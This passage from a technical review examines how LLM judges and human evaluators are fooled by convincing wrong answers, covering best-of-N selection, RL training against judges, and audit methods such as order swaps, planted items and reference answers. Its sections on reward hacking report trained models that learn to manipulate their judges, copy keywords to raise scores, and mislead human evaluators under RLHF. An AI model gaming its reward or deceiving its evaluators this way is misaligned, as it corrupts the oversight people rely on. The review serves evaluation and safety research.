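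These figures are not detection rates. The question names the flaw to look for, which makes the task easier than ordinary judging, and the expected reply is always "yes", so a model inclined to agree will score well. A "no" is ambiguous, because the model may have missed the flaw or failed to write one. The incomplete explanations are especially doubtful. In the prompt's example, the task is to pick the prime number from 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the explanation is that 11 is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. Mancoridis and Hitzig count this as incomplete because it doesn't rule out division by 5. But every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, so the explanation is sufficient, and a model that said so would lose a point.

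Models that agreed with themselves more often across the paper's 12 tests also repeated more medical mistakes from a set that doctors had validated. This link appears when comparing models, but not when comparing topics within a model, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. Still, developers have reason not to treat a model's agreement with its earlier work as proof that it checked the work.

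### When to show the reasoning

Showing a judge the reasoning can expose an error that the bare answer hides. An answer of "1958" gives the judge nothing to inspect, but a chain of reasoning that wavers between two dates, as one of Qwen3-8B's did about Toyota's arrival in the United States, at least shows that the model was unsure. The judge must be able to use this information, though, and Tu and colleagues point out that checking a chain usually takes more ability than judging the answer, because the judge must know the relevant facts and also follow each step.

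Showing the judge the reasoning is therefore most promising when the judge is stronger than the generator or can check individual steps against a source, and when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. It is likely to do harm when a weak judge has only the explanation to go by. A strong judge may also be misled if the generator is strong enough to make its errors coherent.

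Results vary too much between judges to rely on this rule alone. A developer can run the judge with and without the reasoning on answers whose correctness is known, and compare TPR and TNR separately. If showing the reasoning lowers TNR, hiding it is safer when only the final answer matters. A judge comparing models should see explanations from all of them or from none, because otherwise a model may gain an advantage simply by explaining its answers.

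## What happens when answers are trained or selected to please the judge

Convincing wrong answers also appear unintentionally when people use a judge's scores to choose among answers or to train the model that generates them. A score reflects both the answer's quality and the judge's error, so answers that the judge overrates are disproportionately common among the highest scores.

### Picking the highest score

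In an invented example, half of a model's answers to a question are right, and the judge gives each of these 8 out of 10. Another 45% are wrong and get 4. The remaining 5% are also wrong, but the judge gives them 9. This judge would favor the right answer in 90% of pairs containing one right and one wrong answer.

In best-of-N sampling, the user gets a right answer only if the N samples contain at least one right answer and no overrated one. The probability of this is $0.95^N - 0.45^N$.

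| Samples (N) | Average score of the pick | Pick is right | Pick is an overrated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 77% | 19% |
| 16 | 8.6 | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 9.0 | 4% | 96% |

The judge overrates 5% of answers at every batch size, but a batch of 64 almost always contains at least one of them, and one is enough to win. As batches grow, the average score keeps rising, while accuracy first improves and then collapses.

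Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that, in general, the accuracy of the pick approaches the share of right answers among those that get the judge's highest score as N grows. Here that share is zero. If as many right answers as wrong ones got a 9, accuracy would level off at 50%.

A judge that only accepts or rejects is safer. If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance of submitting a right one is

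$$S_N = \text{precision} \times \big(1 - (1-s)^N\big)$$

where $s$ is the share of answers the judge accepts. On any one question, more samples never reduce this chance, but it can't exceed the judge's precision, which, as noted earlier, falls on questions the generator rarely gets right.

Experiments show the same limit. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judge them itself, then used hidden tests to check which ones worked. With one program per problem, 27% passed the tests, and the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points higher. When the judge picked from all 16, the pass rate rose only to 29%, while the gap grew to 59 points.

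In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts checked mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had passed. On questions where two attempts were enough to get a pass, 28% of the passed answers were wrong, compared with 49% on questions that took five to eight attempts. The error rate rose because the questions that took more attempts were harder.

### Training on the verdicts

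Selecting among answers doesn't change the model that generates them, so the rate of errors the judge overrates stays the same. Training can raise that rate, because reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a high reward more frequent. When a model earns more reward without doing the task better, this is called reward hacking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that used agents' scores to improve them and ended up exploiting the judge's sensitivity to keywords. Nothing had directed the program to do this, but copying the vocabulary raised the score more easily than precise work did.

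Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school mathematics with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The judges saw no reference answer and didn't change during training. These are results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 200 problems it hadn't trained on:

| Judge supplying the reward | Answers accepted, before → after | Answers right, before → after |
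|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less. Size alone didn't explain the difference, since judges from three families varied widely even though all had 7 to 8 billion parameters. The answers that fooled them were ordinary, fluent solutions with a mistake. For example, the 7B judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

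The judge isn't always the reason accuracy stays flat. When Wang rewarded the same small model for correct answers, its accuracy didn't clearly improve either, though it didn't collapse as it did under the weak judges. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did gain 5 points when rewarded for correct answers, while no judge produced an average gain of more than 4 points.

A model can also train on its own verdicts. In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote answers to mathematics problems, judged them and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Accuracy was that low because the required format discouraged reasoning, and this matters a great deal. If the generator is right with frequency $a$, the gap between acceptance and accuracy is

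$$\text{gap} = (1-a)(1-\text{TNR}) - a(1-\text{TPR})$$

so it can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and was usually right, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Nor does hacking always occur. In five runs with a Gemma model, three showed it and two didn't.

How far a trained flaw spreads to new questions depends on what the judge rewarded. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs on short factual questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong fact, the trained model memorized it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Rewarded form did carry over, so a judge that favored long answers produced long answers everywhere. This may explain why the mathematics models became more convincing on new problems, since the same way of writing a solution applies to many problems.

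### Ordinary and reasoning judges as the source of reward

When a model is trained to write essays or give advice, a judge often has to supply the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether judges that reason are safer in this role. They treated a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these smaller judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first and were also trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b scored those models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

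With ordinary judges, most of the trained models eventually got the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their score from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving the judge a rubric for each request didn't prevent it either, and neither did penalizing the model for drifting far from its original behavior.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the score from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from the trained Llama 3.1 8B, they found it had learned to manipulate the judge instead of doing what the user asked, so the higher scores didn't show that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

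The same outputs also scored well with a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers with a baseline model's, the Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on difficult technical requests. A version trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on technical requests, close to OpenAI's o3. The other two trained models scored lower, so the success depended partly on the starting model.

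Testing the judges on fixed answers would not have predicted these results. The 14B ordinary judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly better than the 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect), yet gpt-oss-120b gave high ratings only to models trained with the reasoning judge. Reasoning judges that hadn't learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning led to the same falling scores as ordinary ones, so reasoning alone wasn't the cause. Perhaps learning from that reasoning also gave the small judge the large one's weaknesses, so that answers that exploited the first also exploited the second.

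### When people are the judges

An earlier study found a similar effect with human evaluators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward approximates human approval. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the question-answering model, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on judgments of this task. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the evaluators also relied on simple tests.

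The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the text, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
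| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. In programming, approvals and errors both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. These programs were also harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

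In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise a serious objection to the question-answering results. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the text the questions were about. The model in training saw only the opening of that text, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly and could only learn to persuade.

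They reran the experiment with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2 and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. They don't count this as reward hacking, because accuracy didn't fall, but the reward still rose with little gain in correctness. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two experiments. They would be "somewhat surprised" if cut-off prompts explained most of the programming result, though about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

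In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, the original researchers say they left out the text deliberately to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long source, and note that many training systems shorten their inputs. However, their paper mentions neither choice and presents the setup as standard practice. The experiment therefore shows that training on a reward that can't measure correctness can produce answers that mislead people, but it is weak evidence that well-designed RLHF does so.

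### A rising score without rising correctness

In most of these experiments, the training judge's score rises while an independent measure of correctness stays flat or falls. This warning sign can appear early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on legal questions, the reward improved over the first 45 of 476 steps while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 points, and the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

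The measure has to come from questions outside the training set, and how the answers are sampled matters. In one case, Wang found that accuracy rose by 23 points for randomly sampled answers but by only 3.5 for the model's single most likely answers, which could be chance. The model had mostly become more consistent, but the first figure alone would have looked like real learning.

Training against a judge can also cause damage that averages don't show. Yue and Vance trained models to answer or to write "I don't know", using a judge strict enough to reject most answers. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, the model declined to answer 98% of new questions of this kind that it had previously got right, including one about the capital of the Roman Empire. Its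 overall accuracy and rate of "I don't know" looked the same as those of a model trained with equally frequent random rejections, so the loss showed only when results were broken down by type of question.

### A second judge as the independent measure

When there is no answer key, a second judge can check the first, but it may share the first one's errors. Zhou showed the self-trained model's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in the training. The share accepted rose from 48% before training to 57% after it for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen judge. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to accept an answer still let 55% of the wrong ones through. Shared errors explain only part of that figure. All three judges accepted 581 of the wrong answers, but given how lenient each judge was, they would have all accepted about 497 even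 if their errors had been independent.

Using the judges' unanimous verdict as the reward made the problem worse, since a judge left out of the training then accepted 85% of the wrong answers. In the experiment with former capitals, using a majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss as using a single judge.

Wang's results are more encouraging. Wrong answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, and those that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges only partly fooled it. A second judge may therefore be most useful when the first is weak. A fall in the second judge's score is good evidence of reward hacking, but a rise does little to rule it out, as the Arena-Hard results show.

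A second judge can also understate how many wrong answers passed. On the hard questions, Rao and colleagues' experts found that 49% of the passed answers were wrong, while two LLM judges estimated 24% and 13%.

Retraining the judge or having models debate each other may make the reward harder to exploit, but a developer still needs a check that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Zhou uses questions with known answers that are kept from both the judge and the training process. With 200 such questions, the margin of error is at most 7 points, small enough to detect the large gaps in these experiments. The test would not detect a loss of accuracy in a narrow category, such as former capitals, unless the developer included enough questions about it.

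## Finding out in use whether a judge is being misled

In everyday use, the answers a judge sees have no labels, so nobody can count its errors. A developer can change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and see whether it does. This exposes unstable verdicts, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time will pass. To find out how often the judge makes such consistent mistakes, the developer needs some items with known answers.

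### Asking the same judge again

The easiest check is to swap the order of the two answers, which takes one extra verdict per pair. Running the unchanged prompt twice also helps, because a judge may change its verdict for no visible reason. A changed verdict can also mean the two answers are about equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges often pick a winner even when their own average scores for the two answers barely differ.

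A consistent verdict is weak evidence that the judge is right. On the main test set in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's consistent verdicts were wrong.

The next check is to remove the explanation or make the style plain. A program can delete Markdown symbols without touching the words. Shortening an answer takes a model, which may change a claim, so somebody should compare a few rewrites with the originals. If the verdict changes, the judge was relying on what the developer removed, but that doesn't show which verdict is right. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with image questions, about 58% of the net extra passes from adding plain justifications went to wrong answers, while 46% of the answers that passed without an explanation were wrong. An answer that passes only with its explanation therefore deserves a closer look, but it may well be right.

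A third option is to run the judge again with a stricter rubric, such as one that rejects any answer with a material error. In pairwise judging, a changed verdict suggests that the first one was based on something other than correctness. In pointwise judging, a stricter rubric raises the bar for every answer, so an answer that now fails may only have been close to the judge's threshold. Under any rubric, the judge won't penalize an error it hasn't noticed.

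### Thirty verdicts on one item

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, combine several of these checks into a risk score for each item. Five open models judge every pair in both orders under three rubrics: a standard one, a strict one, and one that asks the judge to check facts and instructions before choosing. That makes six conditions and 30 verdicts. Each verdict is a single token, A or B, and the researchers record the probability the judge assigns to it. They then fit this model:

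$$\text{logit}(p_{ijc}) = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \epsilon_{ijc}$$

Here $p_{ijc}$ is the probability that judge $j$ gives to the first answer of item $i$ under condition $c$, and logit converts it to log-odds. The panel's shared preference on the item is $q_i$, and $a_j$ measures how strongly the judge follows it. The judge's general leaning is $b_j$. The condition's effect on all judges is $\delta_c$, its effect on judge $j$ in particular is $\kappa_{jc}$, and $\epsilon_{ijc}$ is noise. The model is fitted without labels for which answer is correct, so $q_i$ measures the panel's preference, which may be wrong.

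The fitted model supplies three warning signs:

- **Uncertainty (U):** the panel's predicted preference is close to 50–50.
- **Mismatch (C):** judges are unsure, or their confidence differs from what the other judges' verdicts predict.
- **Sensitivity (S):** the conditions would move the probabilities a lot.

The researchers convert each sign into a percentile $z$ among unlabelled reference items and combine the three:

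$$\text{risk} = 1 - \big[(1-z^U)(1-z^C)(1-z^S)\big]^{1/3}$$

For one LLMBar pair, the percentiles were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which gives a risk score of 0.79. The judges had split three to two, and the majority was wrong. The score only ranks items against each other, so 0.79 doesn't mean a 79% chance of error.

Ba and colleagues tested how well the risk score predicts errors in the majority verdict. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

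| Test set | Conditions | Items tested per run | All verdicts wrong | Lower-risk half wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 6 | 83 | 37.1% | 23.8% | 0.65 |
| LLMEval² | 6 | 40 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 0.63 |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 3,465 | 34.3% | 19.5% | 0.70 |
| HaluEval | 1 | 4,000 | 19.4% | 7.9% | 0.73 |
| MMLU | 1 | 5,617 | 23.0% | 6.2% | 0.79 |

The score finds riskier verdicts, but it worked worst on the two smallest test sets, the only ones with all 30 conditions. It worked best on data with a single condition, so the study offers little evidence that the extra conditions are worth adding. A much simpler measure, the uncertainty in the judges' average probability, had a mean AUROC of 0.67 across the five test sets, compared with 0.70 for the full score.

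The sensitivity sign is also an indirect measure. It reflects the model's prediction of how the verdict on this item would change, based on each condition's typical effect and on how close the item is, rather than a count of how often the verdict actually changed. A developer who has all 30 verdicts can count the changes directly.

Confident errors matter most when wrong answers are convincing. On LLMBar pairs where the panel's average probability for one answer was at least 80%, the score's AUROC was only 0.54, close to guessing. A better judge would also help more than the score does. In the half of LLMBar with lower risk scores, 24% of the verdicts were still wrong, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 alone gets about 9% of all LLMBar verdicts wrong.

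### Why agreement between judges proves little

Another way to check a verdict is to ask a different judge. If one answer is right and the other wrong, a disagreement means one of the judges is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because both judges may have responded to the same surface cues.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an investment pitch for a Chinese tutoring company at 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10, praising its professional tone and confident projections. Both missed that China had banned for-profit school tutoring in 2021. The researchers then had each judge write down relevant knowledge, its likely biases and a rubric before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

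On 100 writing tasks, this procedure lowered the average correlation between judges' scores from 0.64 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1's texts and from 0.67 to 0.53 for those of a large Qwen3 model. Song and colleagues conclude that the original agreement came largely from surface cues. But the procedure also had each judge write its own rubric, and judges that apply different criteria will agree less. A separate comparison in the paper supports this explanation: giving the judges the same five headings raised the correlation from about 0.24 to 0.62. The researchers had no human ratings, so they can't tell whether the new scores were more accurate. The pitch shows that judges can share a blind spot, but the drop in correlation doesn't show how much of their agreement comes from surface cues.

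Studies with human labels provide firmer evidence. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared LLM and human verdicts on 2,430 pairs about community health. The LLM judges agreed with each other far more than with people (kappa of 0.45 versus 0.13), though the second figure may be lower because people also disagreed with each other.

Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share even more of their errors than the ten open judges described earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two judges that are each wrong on a share $e$ of pairs, with error correlation $\rho$, the share on which both are wrong is

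$$e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

With an error rate of $e = 0.08$ for each judge and a correlation of $\rho = 0.56$ between their errors, both judges are wrong in 4.8% of cases. When they agree, they are wrong about 5% of the time, which is only somewhat better than the 8% for one judge alone. If their errors were independent, that 5% would fall to 0.8%.

A weaker judge shares fewer errors with a leading one but raises many more false alarms. The open judges in the study were right on about 66% of pairs, and their errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the leading models. At these rates, flagging the pairs where such a judge disagrees with the leading judge would flag 35% of all pairs and catch about 55% of the leading judge's errors. Using a second leading judge instead would flag only 6% of pairs and catch 40% of the errors. The better choice depends on how many flagged pairs somebody can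 check.

### Correcting a pass rate with planted items

None of these checks measures how often a judge is wrong. For that, a developer can plant items with known answers among the real ones and count how many right answers the judge accepts (TPR) and how many wrong ones it rejects (TNR). If $\theta$ is the true share of right answers among the real items, then

$$\text{observed pass rate} = \theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{TNR})$$

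and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease rates for test errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Suppose a judge passes 80% of the answers and has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.40 on the planted items. The true share of correct answers is then (0.80 + 0.40 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. About 26 of every 80 answers the judge passes are wrong, but the formula corrects only the total and doesn't identify which answers they are.

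The estimate is also less precise than the raw pass rate. With $n$ real answers, $m_1$ planted right ones and $m_0$ planted wrong ones, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm \frac{1.96}{\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1} \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}$$

where $p$ is the observed pass rate. With 1,000 real answers and 100 planted items of each kind, the example becomes 57% plus or minus 15 points. Planting 400 of each reduces the margin to 10 points. If TPR and TNR add up to 1, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

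A developer should check that planted items labelled "right" are actually right. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), humans reviewed 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they avoided the planted error. None was a clear false alarm, and 22 contained another real error. Counting these flags as the judge's mistakes would have made its TPR look too low.

### When planted errors differ from real ones

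The correction works only if the judge treats planted and real answers alike, but planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. When Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that looked right, most of its attempts were either correct or obviously wrong.

If the TPR or TNR on planted items differs from the real one, the corrected pass rate is off by

$$\frac{\theta\,(\text{TPR}_{\text{real}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{planted}}) + (1-\theta)(\text{TNR}_{\text{planted}} - \text{TNR}_{\text{real}})}{\text{TPR}_{\text{planted}} + \text{TNR}_{\text{planted}} - 1}$$

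as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The division magnifies any mismatch when the judge is weak.

This matters most when the generator improves, because stronger models' errors are harder to reject. Suppose the new generator in the example above is still right 57% of the time, but its errors are more convincing and the real TNR falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The observed pass rate rises from 80% to 89%, and the pass rate corrected with the old figures rises from 57% to 82%. The developer would report a 25-point gain when accuracy had not changed. The raw pass rate would have been less misleading, since it rises by only 9 points.

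Fiedler found a real case in which a judge ranked the less accurate model higher. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a Mistral judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's acceptance rates on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind. The main reason was that the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

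Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays accurate when the planted items and the real answers contain different shares of right answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in a test, with an average bias below 0.7 points. But the proof assumes that TPR and TNR stay the same, so a generator whose mistakes are harder to spot is still a problem.

The best planted errors are the current generator's own mistakes, labelled by people and left in their original style. They should also come from the kind of data the judge is used on. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one judge's error rate was 2% on film titles from MovieLens and 22% on Amazon products.

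The judge's pass rate is a warning sign that takes no extra work to check. A judge with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.40 should pass between 60% and 95% of any set of answers. If it passes 50% or 98% of a large set, the planted rates don't apply to that set, though a pass rate inside the range doesn't prove that they do.

### Deciding which cases to check

A program or a search should settle whatever it can before a person gets involved, such as by running code against tests, redoing a calculation, or looking up a quotation. Venkat and Anjali's revised system has the generator answer each question five times and compares the query results. It shows the answer if at least four results agree and no other check finds a problem, shows it with a warning if three agree, and otherwise withholds it. On one benchmark, this reduced the share of correct answers withheld from 49.0% to 8.8%, and 95.7%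 of the answers shown without a warning were right, compared with 92.6% of all answers.

Execution can't catch a misread question, though. In an illustrative case from the same paper, a query counts the sites in a state that hold a certain chemical. It returns 2 when the true number is 213, because the organization stopped filling in the location column years ago. The query runs without an error, and five attempts could all return 2. Somebody who knows the data has to check such cases.

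For answers that no program or search can settle, the following rule uses the warning signs without treating them as proof:

1. Group the answers by what the cheap checks found: a flip after swapping, a changed verdict without the explanation, a disagreement between judges, or no warning.
2. Have people label a random sample from each group, and estimate the share $p$ of wrong verdicts in it.
3. Send the whole group to a person if $p \times L > c$, where $L$ is the cost of acting on a wrong verdict and $c$ is the cost of a review.
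4. Draw new samples whenever the generator, the judge or the source of the questions changes.

If a review costs $5 and a wrong verdict costs $100, for example, a group is worth reviewing when more than 5% of its verdicts are wrong. (This assumes that the reviewer catches the errors.)

Estimating $p$ also protects reviewers from false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes 21 LLM evaluators in use at the education company MagicSchool, warns that even with a 1% false-alarm rate, false alarms can far outnumber real failures once failures become rare. If one answer in 1,000 is bad and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, at least 90% of its flags are false.

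The group without warnings needs a sample too, because errors that all the judges share will end up there. Even if reviewers find no wrong verdicts in a sample of 100, the true share in the group could still be as high as 3%.

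## Giving the judge a reference answer or making it solve the question first

Many of the errors described so far happen because the judge lacks the right answer. A developer can supply one as a reference. If none is available, the judge can write its own answer before it assesses the candidates (solve-first judging). A correct reference helps nearly every judge, but a judge's own answer helps mainly on questions it can already solve.

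### No reference, the judge's own answer or a human one

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared these options on questions where correctness matters more than style. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question was how a two-year telephone lease with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000 affects the accounts for its first nine months. The worked answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, for an expense of $7,875. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six models answer all 200. Annotators graded each of the 1,200 answers three times, marking an answer wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

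Five of the six models then served as judges. In the pairwise test, each pair contained one right and one wrong answer, and the judge saw the two answers in both orders. The table shows the judges' agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa. A judge "solved" a question if the annotators had marked its own answer right.

| Judge | Solved: no reference | Solved: own answer | Solved: human reference | Failed: no reference | Failed: own answer | Failed: human reference |
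|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o, given its own answer as the reference, agreed closely with the annotators on questions it had solved and hardly at all on questions it had failed. A human reference removed most of that difference and made the size of the judge less important. Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference agreed with the annotators as closely as GPT-4o without one on solved questions (0.78 for both) and much more closely on failed ones (0.63 against 0.30). The comparison is loose because the two models failed different questions.

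The benefit of human references may be slightly overstated, because the financial professionals graded the answers using the same references. A mistake in a reference would have misled them and the judge in the same way. The judges are from 2024, and current models would solve more of these questions, but the pattern should still matter on the ones they fail.

### When solving first helps

A simple model shows why solving first can backfire. Suppose that the judge solves a question with probability $a$ and accepts only candidates that match its own answer. When both the judge and the candidate are wrong, they make the same mistake with probability $m$. Then

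$$\text{TPR} = a \qquad \text{TNR} = 1 - (1-a)\,m$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $m = 0.4$, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. With $a = 0.3$, it accepts 30% of right answers and 28% of wrong ones, so its approval barely distinguishes between them. Approval is evidence that an answer is right only if $a$ is above $m/(1+m)$. In Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice data, two wrong models picked the same option 42% or 60% of the time, which would put that threshold at 30% or 38%.

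Real judges don't follow their own answers so strictly, and they have some ability to judge without them. The practical question is whether solving first improves on that. If it raises kappa by $G$ on solved questions and lowers it by $L$ on failed ones, it helps overall when the share of solved questions is above roughly

$$\frac{L}{G+L}$$

For GPT-4o, $G$ is 0.08 and $L$ is 0.14, so it has to solve more than about 64% of the questions for answering first to help. It solved 68% of the finance questions and 75% of the MT-Bench questions, so the gain was small. Llama's threshold is about 36%. These figures are rough because kappas don't average exactly and the margins of error are about as large as some of the effects. In pointwise judging, the judge's own answer had no consistent effect.

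Writing down an answer first helps even a model that could already solve the question, because models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve, as *S2J* (2025) also found. Solving first gives the judge an answer to compare with the candidates. When Lin and colleagues had judges use their own answers as references, how well the models judged became closely tied to how well they solved the questions. A developer can then pick a judge by its scores on ordinary tests, though this method makes a judge's accuracy easier to predict and doesn't necessarily raise it.

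It is safer to have the model solve the question in a separate call that doesn't include the candidates. Otherwise a candidate's mistake can end up in the judge's working, as happened when GPT-4 added up the price of the books. A brief instruction to solve first may also do little if the judge has no room to reason, as in the test with image questions. A judge also shouldn't grade its own answers against a reference it wrote itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, and that the gap was especially large when they used their own reference or had none.

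### One strong solver and many cheap judges

A different model from the judge can solve the question. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference for each question with reasoning switched on, then asked cheap decision models only whether a response's final answer matched the reference. On JudgeBench, this raised Kev-4B's accuracy from 67% to 88% and Jev's from 82% to 91%. GPT-5.6 scored 93% when it judged the pairs itself with reasoning.

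For a single pair, the saving is modest, because GPT-5.6 still has to solve the question. A thousand JudgeBench verdicts cost $4.47 with Kev-4B and a reference, compared with $6.76 for GPT-5.6 alone. The saving is much larger in best-of-16 sampling, where one reference serves 16 answers:

| Method | Correct answer picked | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with a GPT-5.6 reference | 90.8% | $0.0051 |
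| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 91.2% | $0.0827 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.6% | $0.1308 |

The accuracy figures cover 180 questions with a single right answer, so the first two methods are indistinguishable.

The reference also removed the effect of style. On a sample of RM-Bench pairs, Jev's accuracy was 13 points lower when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one than when the right answer was. With a reference, the difference was 0.1 points, presumably because style doesn't affect whether two final answers match.

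Giving the judge a reference answer fails when a question has no single right answer. On RewardBench 2's questions about following precise instructions, Kev-4B picked the best of four answers 50% of the time with a checklist and 28% with a reference, where guessing would give 25%. A response can match the reference's content and still break an instruction about form.

### Wrong and incomplete references

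MT-Bench supplies references, written by GPT-4, for its mathematics and reasoning questions. When Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40, they found that 15 had a wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning. They corrected these before running their main experiment. To measure the harm that a bad reference does, they also edited good references so that the final answer changed. These are the results for the five judges on questions that GPT-4o can answer:

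| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
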